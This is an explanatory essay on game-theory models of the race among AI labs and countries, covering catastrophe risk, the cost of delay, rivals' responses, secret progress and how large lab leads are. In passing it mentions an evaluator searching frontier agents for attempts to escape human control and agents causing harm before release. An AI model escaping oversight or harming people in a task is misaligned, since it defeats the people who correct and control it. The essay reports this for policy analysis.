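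*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes two of the early model's assumptions. The players are two countries that must each either race or pause, and a catastrophe can be far worse than losing. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the countries expect a catastrophe to do little damage, both race, especially when they are nearly level. If they expect more damage, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. If they expect still more, both pause. Unlike the payoff tables for two equal labs, the model also allows for a case in which one country is well ahead and pauses out of caution, while the other keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake.

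### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put more of those resources into speed, so the technology arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

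The model also shows that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. With fewer firms, reaching the goal is worth the risk to the firm that gets there. Dziuda, quoted by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), explains that the other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

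Suppose that winning is worth 2, that a catastrophe would be a loss of 10, and that the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent whoever wins. A firm with no rivals would not build the system, because it could expect a gain of 1.4 from winning and a loss of 3 from catastrophe. If rivals will build the system anyway, the firm faces the expected loss of 3 whether or not it competes, and competing gives it a chance of winning.

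This reasoning is sound only if the firm's entry adds little to the danger. If its entry makes other firms hurry, or if its own system is a new source of risk, staying out makes the world safer. A lab that says "someone else would build it anyway" is assuming that its own entry adds little danger, even if it doesn't say so.

Executives who warn that AI could be catastrophic while spending billions to build it first may therefore be sincere. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may support common rules out of self-interest, since a limit on everyone relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety. A firm that wanted rules to keep newcomers out would also call for them publicly, so we can infer little about a firm's motive from its public support alone.

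### What a month of delay is worth

Gan's model of three competing labs shows how far the pace each lab picks for itself can lie from the pace they would pick together. Each lab chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole climb to AI that surpasses human scientists. A lab that gets through has a business worth $B$, and one lab also wins a prize $\Pi$, the value of commercial leadership. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them. With $N$ labs, the payoff to each is

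$$U = \exp\left(-\frac{H_1 + \dots + H_N}{N}\right)\; e^{-rT}\;(p\,\Pi + B)$$

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens. $H$ is the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards over the climb, and each lab contributes one $N$th of the industry's total when all labs go at the same speed. For example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. The second factor discounts the reward at a monthly rate $r$ over the $T$ months the lab takes to arrive. The last factor is the lab's business plus its chance $p$ of winning the prize.

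That chance depends on arrival dates. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by $e^{\kappa}$, so a higher $\kappa$ means a larger market advantage from arriving early. Gan sets $\kappa$ at 0.075. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together then has a 55 percent chance of winning, instead of one third.

Let $V$ be the net reduction in cumulative hazard if every lab delays by one more month. Gan calls this the value of a month. At the racing speed, an extra month of safety learning removes about 10.8 percentage points of cumulative hazard, and an extra month of exposure to dangerous models adds back 2.6, so $V$ is a little over 8 percentage points.

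A lab deciding alone whether to take an extra month compares what it gains with what it gives up:

1. The lab slows only its own work, which accounts for one $N$th of the danger. The industry's cumulative hazard falls by $V/N$.
2. Waiting a month for the reward costs the lab $r$.
3. Waiting also lowers its chance of the prize. If the labs start level, this costs $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$, where $\pi = \Pi/(\Pi + NB)$ is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.

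The lab accepts the month if the gain in safety is at least as large as the two costs:

$$\frac{V}{N} \;\ge\; r + \frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N}$$

Multiplying both sides by $N$ gives the condition for a racing lab:

$$V \;\ge\; Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Under a common rule, all the labs take the month together. Cumulative hazard falls by the full $V$. Nobody loses ground, because every lab arrives a month later and some lab still wins the prize. The only cost left is the wait, so labs choosing a rule for their joint benefit accept the month if

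$$V \;\ge\; r$$

Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and a prize share of 0.5. For a racing lab, $Nr$ is then 0.75 percent and $\kappa(N-1)\pi$ is 7.5 percent. These add up to about 8.3 percent, which is how much of the cumulative hazard a month of delay must remove before the lab accepts it. Under a common rule, the delay needs to remove only 0.25 percent.

If a month's delay would remove a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the labs would accept it together, because they would gain twenty times what they would lose. Each lab would refuse it alone, because it would count only a third of the benefit, about 1.7 percent, against a private loss of 2.75 percent. It would refuse even though a catastrophe in the model destroys everything it has.

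### Racing compared with a common rule

The difference between the two conditions leads to very different speeds:

| | Share of compute in capability research | Months to complete the climb | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Best common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

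These inputs are illustrative scenarios, not estimates. Gan chose $\kappa$ to produce the 50 percent research share, so the model shows how strong the contest for leadership would have to be to make labs race at that speed. It doesn't prove that competition has this effect. If the contest were half as strong, racing labs would put only 8 percent into research and take about 29 months. If it were twice as strong, they would put all the compute not reserved for safety into research.

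It takes both the prize and the shared danger to explain the 50 percent. If speed no longer helped to win the prize, labs would choose a research share of 0.33 percent. If they still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger its own research adds, they would choose 3.1 percent. The two effects multiply because a lab that counts only a third of the danger in effect gives triple weight to every private gain from speed.

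Safer technology wouldn't end the race. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing labs would use part of the improvement to go faster, raising their research share to 61 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 66 percent.

The results are less extreme when Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A racing lab would then accept a month of delay only if it removed at least 1.7 percent of cumulative hazard. That threshold is about seven times the one under a common rule, compared with 33 times in the earlier case. A common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe from 25 to about 4 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points compared with 69 in the earlier case. The rule would still be strict, because the climb would take about four years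 instead of 18 months by Gan's formula for arrival dates.

Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Gan thinks the model's figure should be higher than a general forecast because it assumes that the climb happens at full speed. If the figure were still below about 12 percent, impatience and the uncounted danger would be enough to push labs past a 50 percent research share, even without a contest for leadership. Commercial rivalry is therefore a more convincing explanation of the race for someone who thinks the danger is large.

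The model leaves out customers, who would like better AI models sooner, and everyone outside the labs who would suffer in a catastrophe. Including either group would change the best common speed. The model also assumes that the danger ends once the climb is complete. If the danger continued, the calculation would have to include how delay affects the later risk.

### More labs

Gan's racing condition depends on the number of labs, $N$. With two labs, an extra month must remove 5 percent of cumulative hazard before either will accept it. The threshold rises to 8.3 percent with three labs and 10.6 percent with four. Two racing labs take about 28 months and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four take under 15 months and face an 81 percent chance. Each added lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and reduces each lab's share of the danger.

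In Polborn's 2025 model, by contrast, the danger is greatest with two competing labs. Each lab decides how much to restrain its technology, and the most reckless lab alone determines the risk for everyone. A lab that restrains its technology less than the others therefore takes the whole increase in danger into account, however many labs there are. But it gains less when there are more labs, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner among five labs than between two. This result holds when labs value victory much less than they fear catastrophe. Even then, a single developer is safer than any number of competitors.

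The disagreement is mainly about what an extra lab adds. Gan's main version divides a fixed amount of danger among the labs. In another version, each lab adds its own danger, and individual labs may then slow down as more join, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. New labs in Gan's model also bring their own computing power, whereas in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues they draw on a fixed supply. When chips are as scarce as they were in 2026, a fixed supply describes the short run better. A new lab then takes some of its compute from existing labs, and the danger comes from how the industry uses its chips rather than how many it has.

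## How rivals respond when one lab slows down

When one lab slows down alone, its rivals may carry on as before. They may speed up, because the slower lab has left them more of the market to win. Or they may slow down too, because the race has become less close or because they also fear a catastrophe. How much one lab's slowdown helps the rest of the world depends heavily on how its rivals respond.

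Economists who have modelled this choice reach quite different answers. In one model, rivals also slow down a little, and one lab's slowdown achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. In another, two firms that watch each other can keep to a safe pace without a contract or government backing.

### One lab of three holds back

Gan starts with three racing labs that each put half their compute into capability research, then cuts one lab's share to 0.06 percent, the level that the best common rule would set for all three. The other two labs choose the shares that are best for them, which lowers their shares only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction that the same cut would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

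Milder restraint does about as well in proportion:

| Research share of the lab that holds back | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if it acts alone | Chance if all three labs make the same cut | Part of the common rule's gain achieved alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the reduction in risk comes from the restrained lab's own work becoming safer. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would be about 61 percent under Gan's formula for the industry's hazard. The lab's own restraint accounts for about 14 of the 18 percentage points, and its rivals' response for the other four. This follows from the assumption that each lab contributes a third of the danger when all go at the same speed. If the lab that slows down were already the most careful of the three,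 the risk would fall by less.

The field hardly slows when one lab does. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, two labs at 35 percent reach AI that surpasses human scientists in month 20 instead of month 18, while the restrained lab gets there in month 69.

With rivals four years ahead, the cautious lab's chance of winning the commercial prize drops from one third to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff in the model falls by roughly a fifth, even though all three labs are now more likely to survive. Each rival's expected payoff about doubles, because the rivals get most of the benefit of a safer race and divide the prize between them.

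### When rivals slow and when they speed up

When one lab slows down, its rivals have reasons both to be more careful and to hurry. Each is now more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe. But a head start also adds more to a lab's chance of winning when that chance is near one half than when it is one third, just as a single goal matters most in a level match.

Gan works out which effect is stronger after a small cut by one of $N$ level labs. Let $\Pi$ be the prize and $B$ the value of the rest of a lab's business. The rivals slow down if

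$$\frac{\Pi}{B} > N(N-2)$$

and speed up if the prize is smaller than that. With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so the one remaining rival always slows down a little. With three labs the prize must be worth more than three times the rest of the business, with four labs eight times, and with five labs fifteen times. In a crowded field, then, a lab that eases off is more likely to make its rivals go faster.

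In Gan's reference case, three labs compete for a prize worth exactly three times the rest of the business. At that ratio, rivals do not react when one lab makes a very small cut. A large cut moves the rivals' chances of winning close to one half, and protecting what they have becomes their stronger motive. A racing lab in this case accepts a month's delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. When one competitor is practically out of the contest, that threshold drops to about 7.5 points, and the drop is enough to bring research down to 35 percent.

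Nobody knows the ratio of $\Pi$ to $B$ for real labs. If the first company to build far more capable AI will dominate the economy, the prize is enormous, and rivals will probably slow down somewhat when one lab does. If AI becomes an ordinary industry where several sellers do well, rivals will probably speed up instead. But a very large prize also makes every lab race harder to begin with.

Rivals may also ignore the slowdown. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe hits every player, whoever causes it. A player deciding whether to move now or wait counts the same loss either way, so the loss doesn't affect the decision. The players therefore race as if there were no danger, however large the catastrophe would be. This result holds only if a player expects about the same danger whether it or its rival goes first. A lab that believes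 its own haste adds to the danger has a reason to hesitate, which the model leaves out.

### Why a promise to go slowly would not hold

If all three of Gan's labs promise to keep to the 0.06 percent share but nothing enforces the promise, each lab gains by speeding up again. At the promised pace, another month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by only 0.25 percentage points, which is far too little to make the delay worthwhile for a lab acting in its own interest.

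Under the payoff formula, each lab would break the promise, even though all three would be better off keeping it than racing from the start. If one lab goes back to 50 percent while the other two keep the promise, it arrives 51 months before them and has a 96 percent chance of the prize. Its expected payoff rises by about 40 percent, although the chance of catastrophe rises from 6 percent to roughly 40 percent. The other two labs lose about two thirds of their expected payoff.

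The two faithful labs cannot do anything about it, because Gan's model fixes every lab's research share from the start. Real companies can respond.

### Two firms that can match each other's pace

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) read the exchange as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

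*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh published in September, examines whether such firms need an agreement. In its model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. The danger begins when the more capable firm passes the safety threshold, the level of capability that safety knowledge can handle. This threshold rises at a fraction $g$ of the firms' top speed.

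Two strategies matter most. A firm that follows the racing strategy goes at full speed whatever happens. A firm that follows the pacing strategy looks at where it stands:

- If it is behind, it races until it has caught up.
- If it is ahead, it may advance a chosen distance past the safety threshold, but then it pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up.
- If the two are level, it races while both are below the threshold and moves at speed $g$ once they reach it. It pauses if they are slightly past it and races if they are far past it.

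A numerical example shows when pacing is worthwhile. Both firms start exactly at the threshold, with profits of 1 a year, and discount the future at $r = 0.10$ a year. When both go at full speed, each firm's profit grows 4 percent a year ($\alpha - \beta = 0.04$), where $\alpha$ is the boost from its own progress and $\beta$ is the loss from its rival's. Safety knowledge advances half as fast as the firms can, so $g = 0.5$. Past the threshold, the hazard is a constant $\lambda$ per year.

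If both keep to the safe pace forever, their profits grow by only 2 percent a year, but they run no risk. The stream of profits is worth

$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)} = \frac{1}{0.10 - 0.02} = 12.5$$

If both race forever, profits grow twice as fast, but each year's profits arrive only if no disaster has happened yet. The hazard therefore acts like extra discounting:

$$R = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda} = \frac{1}{0.06 + \lambda}$$

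Joint racing and joint pacing are worth the same when the hazard $\lambda$ is 0.02, or 2 percent a year. Above that, both firms do better by pacing together. At 3 percent, for instance, joint racing is worth 11.1.

Pacing is better for both firms, but that does not make it stable, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. A firm's gain from breaking away depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately. Suppose a firm's profit rises by 10 percent with each year of its own full-speed progress and falls by 6 percent with each year of its rival's. At a hazard of 3 percent, a firm that raced while its rival kept to the safe pace forever would get 16.7, compared with 12.5 if both kept to the safe pace, and its rival would get 7.1. If the two firms had to choose once and for all, both would race.

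But if the rival starts racing as soon as the first firm does, breaking away brings the first firm 11.1 instead of 16.7, and it is better off pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms can keep each other pacing by threatening to race forever once either one stops.

The threat of a race can deter a firm only if the hazard is at least $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, which is 2 percent in the example. Below that level, a firm can guarantee itself the value of joint racing by going at full speed, whatever its rival does, so the threat does not deter it. More generally, pacing must be worth at least as much as racing to each firm at every level of capability they will reach later, or the arrangement would break down when they got there.

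The threat must also be believable, which means a firm must prefer racing once its rival races. Here it does so up to a hazard of $(1-g)\alpha$, or 5 percent. Between 2 and 5 percent, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. Above 5 percent, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm with a lead at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will. It values the safe interval more than the part of its lead it gives up.

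Finally, safety knowledge cannot be too far behind. While two evenly matched firms wait for it beyond the threshold, their profits don't grow and the danger from their existing systems continues. At a hazard of 3 percent, the formulas imply that they will wait up to about 2.6 years. If safety knowledge would take longer to catch up, both would do better to keep racing, so firms that want to keep to a safe pace have to start before the gap becomes too wide.

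In the range where both outcomes are stable, a lone slowdown can fail by a small margin. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which uses different numbers, a firm with a slight lead is exactly at the safety threshold. If its rival will also pace after catching up, the leader does best to slow down at once. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 to the leader, and racing immediately is worth 0.3448. Racing is worth about 1.5 percent more, so a firm that cares only about profit will race.

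### Progress that rivals cannot see

A rival's threat to respond deters a firm from changing course only if the rival would notice the change in time. The rival may not see a new model until its release, and GPT-4 was officially released seven months after its training ended. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that each model stays hidden from the rival for a fixed period $L$ before its maker deploys it.

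A firm that secretly switches from the safe pace to full speed gains a lead of $(1-g)L$, where $g$ is the safe pace as a fraction of full speed and $L$ is the delay before its rival finds out. With $g = 0.5$ and a delay of one year, the lead equals half a year of progress at full speed. The rival then starts racing too, but both firms have the same top speed, so it never closes the gap. The cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster happens.

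In the example with a 3 percent hazard, cheating pays once the delay is longer than about 4.8 years. At a hazard of 2.2 percent, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the limit is about ten months. These figures are not reassuring for AI, because profits in the example change slowly. If the growth rates, the discount rate and the hazard were all ten times as high, the firms would act ten times sooner. The 4.8-year limit would then fall to less than six months, and cheating would pay with a delay like GPT-4's.

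Hidden progress affects whether pacing is stable only between the lower and upper borders. Below the lower border, pacing is unstable however short the delay, and above the upper border, it is stable however long the delay. Joint racing remains a possible outcome at every delay, so openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

The model may understate the problem because it assumes a hidden system creates neither profit nor danger until its maker deploys it. Real systems can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A firm that raced in secret could endanger its rival before the rival knew to respond.

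Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding outside evaluators in labs as a remedy. If the evaluators report a lab's internal progress to its rivals as it happens, the rivals learn of it with almost no delay. A company might want to commit to this out of self-interest, because it makes both its own restraint and its rival's easier to sustain.

Four competing labs have already given the same outside evaluator, METR, access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But METR was looking for agents that might escape human control, and did not compare the companies' speed. To deter a lab from secretly speeding up, evaluators would have to measure speed continuously and tell the other labs quickly. METR's later study of Anthropic's pace took months, and much of the evidence stayed secret.

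Gan examines complete openness, in which every lab publishes all its capability findings at once. No lab can get ahead, so speed no longer helps to win the prize. Each lab's research also raises capability and danger for everyone, so each lab weighs the whole danger against its own impatience. In the model, the labs slow to the pace the common rule would set, even though no one imposes it. In practice, labs publish with delays and gaps, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The result also doesn't help a lab that acts alone, because its competitors could use its findings while keeping their own secret.

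### Restraint that rivals cannot see

Secrecy can hide a lab's slowdown from its rivals, as well as a speedup. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can each stop but never restart. Each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. Until then, the rival keeps advancing, so it gains on the firm that stopped and the danger continues.

Once the rival knows, it stops only if the hazard is at least as high as the rate at which further progress would raise its profits. If another year at full speed would add about 50 percent to its profits, it carries on until the hazard reaches 50 percent a year. This threshold is alarmingly high because the rival counts disaster only as lost profit. Below the threshold, the rival keeps going after the other lab stops. It may still stop sooner than it would have in a close race, because in some markets extra capability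 is worth less to a firm whose competitor has already dropped back.

If each firm suspects strongly enough that the other is a fanatic that will never stop, both race until disaster comes, even if neither is a fanatic. With moderate trust, stopping together and racing forever are both stable outcomes. With high trust, two reasonable firms are unlikely to race forever, because each is willing to stop first.

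Better monitoring can help or hurt. It makes stopping first less risky, since a reasonable rival will find out and follow sooner. But it also makes it more attractive to keep racing until there is proof that the other firm has stopped, which can ruin a plan to stop on the same day. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, moderately good monitoring is worse than either very poor or very good monitoring. The danger is extreme, with a hazard of 100 percent a year, and each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that the other is reasonable. A planned joint stop can hold if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, the firms always race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only if the news takes less than seven months.

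### People in a simulated race

The models assume that firms calculate correctly and care only about profit. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

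In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. If both players chose safe development, each earned 1 point, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

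The winner's risk of losing everything from the race rose in proportion to how often they had played unsafe. A winner who had played unsafe in every round faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and one who had done so in half the rounds faced half that risk.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected a separate test of people's appetite for gambling to predict their choices. Neither prediction was correct. Players chose the unsafe move 56 percent of the time in both groups, and 64 percent of the time in a 10 percent group that the researchers added later.

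The prize may explain why even a maximum risk of 90 percent deterred so few players. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, one unsafe move is enough to win. That move carries a 10 percent risk of losing everything, but it raises the expected score from 59 points to 99. Players therefore gain by being slightly less careful than their opponent, whatever the maximum risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to make an unsafe move when their rival had just made one. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. In the fullest version, they were still nearly twice as high for a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe. The effect was smaller in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for lasting differences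 between pairs. There it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe play, is weaker. When both players have just played safe, each extra step of lead lowers a player's odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this result is significant only if the analysis controls for the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern tends to reverse, and players who are ahead are more likely to play unsafe again.

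The experiment gives some support to the idea that people match a rival's restraint or haste. It is much weaker evidence of how companies would behave. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, and in the models, fear of a shared disaster sustains restraint. Every participant had a rival, so the researchers had no comparison group without competition. The stakes were a few pounds, and nobody had to answer to investors or regulators. The patterns are also correlations that the researchers found after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

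### Why the two models differ

Rivals respond so little in Gan's model mainly because they cannot make their pace depend on what others do later, which Gan lists among the model's limits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms react continuously, so each can offer to hold back if the others do. Real labs are somewhere in between. They order chips and data centres years in advance, but OpenAI stopped and restarted its largest training run within weeks in August.

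The models also differ on which labs create the danger. In Gan's model, every lab's research adds to it, so a lab that slows down always removes some danger, even if no other lab follows. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends only on the most capable firm, so when two firms are equally capable, a slowdown by one reduces the danger only if it changes what the other does.

When only two labs compete, a lab that races to punish its rival for abandoning the safe pace puts pressure only on that rival. With three or more, it also puts pressure on the labs that kept to the safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh analyse only two firms, but there were five frontier labs at the end of 2025.

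In Gan's model, a lab that commits to a slow pace whatever happens reduces danger modestly but dependably. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same commitment can backfire. In the example above, a rival facing a firm that will keep to the safe pace forever gets 16.7 from racing and only 12.5 from pacing, so it speeds up. The rival holds back only if it believes that the other firm will start racing as soon as the rival does.

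## How much time a leading lab can give up

If a lab slows down and its rivals carry on, the time it can give up depends on how far ahead it started. Its lead is the time the nearest rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. Suppose two labs advance equally fast at full speed and one is six months ahead. If the leader stops, the rival draws level after six months. If the leader continues at half speed, it loses half a month of its lead every month, so the rival needs a year. In general, a leader with a lead of $L$ months that runs at a fraction $f$ of full speed stays ahead for

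$$\frac{L}{1-f}$$

months. In its year at half speed the leader makes six months' worth of progress, so it has given up six months, exactly as it would have by stopping. It can spread the slowdown however it likes, but it can spend the lead only once.

Published estimates usually give the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level. This lag equals the lead, the time the rival will need to reach the leader's current level, only if the rival progresses as fast as the leader did.

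### Ahead of whom, and with which model

Outsiders can compare labs' released models but rarely know how good the unreleased ones are. In mid-April 2026, Anthropic was second in released models. Its best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 159. But Anthropic was also withholding Mythos Preview, which could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in supposedly secure networks, according to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026). Anthropic may therefore have been first in internal models, depending on what OpenAI was holding back.

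A company's lead over domestic rivals limits how long it can slow down alone and still be first in its own country. If all the country's labs slowed down together, the limit would be the country's lead over foreign developers.

### Four months on paper, one week in practice

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter two days later gave it a score of 174, against 169 for the previous best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, Epoch AI calculates, so the lead in months was

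$$\frac{174-169}{14}\times 12 \approx 4.3$$

By this arithmetic, Anthropic could have stopped work until mid-March without anyone catching up. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, and it roughly tied Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists the two together at the top of the index.

Training and testing a frontier model takes longer than a week, so OpenAI's new model must have been nearly finished when Fable 5.2 came out. Anthropic was four months ahead of OpenAI's released models, but its lead over OpenAI's unreleased work, if any, was much smaller.

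Earlier records also show how poorly the arithmetic predicts the time a rival needs. The table gives four occasions when Google DeepMind or Anthropic took the top score from OpenAI, with the first three calculated from Epoch AI's dated scores:

| New record | Margin in points | Lead at 14 points a year | Time until another lab matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 2.0 | 1.7 months | 16 days |
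| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 2.8 | 2.4 months | 23 days |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 0.8 | 0.7 months | at least 54 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 5 | 4.3 months | about 8 days |

The lead with the smallest margin lasted longest, through a summer in which OpenAI interrupted its own training. OpenAI held the record from April to November 2025 by releasing three more record-setting models, so we can't infer from those seven months how long it could have stopped without losing the lead. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes of leader since GPT-4's release in March 2023, or about one every four months.

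The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the trend rate. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an earlier Epoch AI analysis by Lee, gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but by November its score was 169. Whatever the reason, those three points equal about two and a half months of progress, more than half of the lead that Fable 5.2 appeared to have.

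The order of the labs also depends on the task. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led overall and in mathematics, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a benchmark of professional tasks in 11 fields, but did badly at software engineering. For pacing, a lead in AI research itself probably matters most because it can grow on its own, but a general index may miss it.

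The November episode doesn't show which lab was ahead internally. Two days before Fable 5.2's release, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) described a research system that had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove an 18-year-old conjecture in quantum computing. That model may have been Fable 5.2 under another name, or its successor. OpenAI may also have had a successor to its own latest model. A lab that wanted to use its lead for safety work would have to guess how long that lead was, and a cautious guess in November would have been a few weeks.

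### When findings leak

Rivals learn from their own research, and also by reading the leader's papers, hiring its staff and studying its products. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this for a leading and a following country. The same arithmetic can be applied to two labs, though the numbers would differ.

Let $G_0$ be the capability gap at the moment the leader halts, and $a$ the amount of capability the follower adds each month by its own research. Let $\delta$ be the share of the remaining gap that closes each month because the leader's findings spread, which Gan calls diffusion. The follower catches up after

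$$T^* = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}, \qquad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}$$

months, where $u$ compares what the follower gains from diffusion with what it gains from its own work when the leader halts.

Take a gap that the follower would need six months to close by its own research, so that $G_0/a = 6$. If 10 percent of the remaining gap diffuses each month, $u$ is 0.6 and

$$T^* = \frac{\ln 1.6}{0.1} \approx 4.7$$

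The leak has cost the leader 1.3 months. If 30 percent diffused each month, the follower would need only 3.4 months.

Diffusion also has an effect that favours a leader who stops. A halted leader produces nothing new, so a follower that copies has less left to copy as it gets closer, and its progress slows. In the 10 percent example, a follower that had been keeping pace with the leader would have a calendar lag of 3.75 months but need 4.7 months to catch up after the leader halts. The difference is much larger in Gan's main scenario, where a follower six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch up. Gan calculated the 81 percent from the lag and catch-up time in the AI Futures Project's scenario, and nobody has measured how much followers really copy.

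A leader that slows down without stopping may never lose first place, because the follower overtakes only if the leader's speed falls below $a$, the speed of the follower's own research. Let $a$ be one unit a month in the 10 percent example. The leader was then advancing at 1.6 units a month while the follower kept pace. If the leader slows to 1.3, the gap shrinks from six units and levels off at three. At that gap, the follower would need 2.6 months to catch a halted leader, down from 4.7, so the leader has less room to stop later.

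In Gan's main scenario, a leader can cut its research share from 50 percent to 0.86 percent and stay ahead because the follower's research is so slow. That follower does not closely resemble a rival lab in the same country, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have enormous amounts of compute and strong research. When Gan gives the follower as much compute as the leader and keeps it six months behind, the follower catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

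The formula describes a steady leak, but most of the gap could close at once if someone stole a finished model's weights, the numbers that make it work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, for more than a month to strengthen its defences against such theft. The delay served safety, since a thief could remove the model's safeguards, but it also protected the company's lead, so a purely commercial firm might have made the same choice.

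### The American lead over China

Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, according to a January 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. More recent scores suggest a somewhat shorter lag. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3, a level American models first reached with GPT-5.4 Pro four and a half months earlier. Uncertainty in Kimi K3's score alone means the lag could be anywhere from about three to seven months. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, released in August, was about five months behind on the same measure, slightly less than the six-to-seven-month lag in cyber capabilities.

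These are calendar lags between released models. If Chinese developers rely heavily on American findings, they would need longer than the lag to catch up if the United States stopped, as Gan's follower does. If they can do most of the research themselves, they would need about as long as the lag, or less if their own research is speeding up. Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the American advantage may not last, because it rests mainly on better access to compute and China is determined to close that gap. Gan's comparison supports this worry, because more compute for the follower shortens the time it needs to catch up even when the lag today is unchanged.

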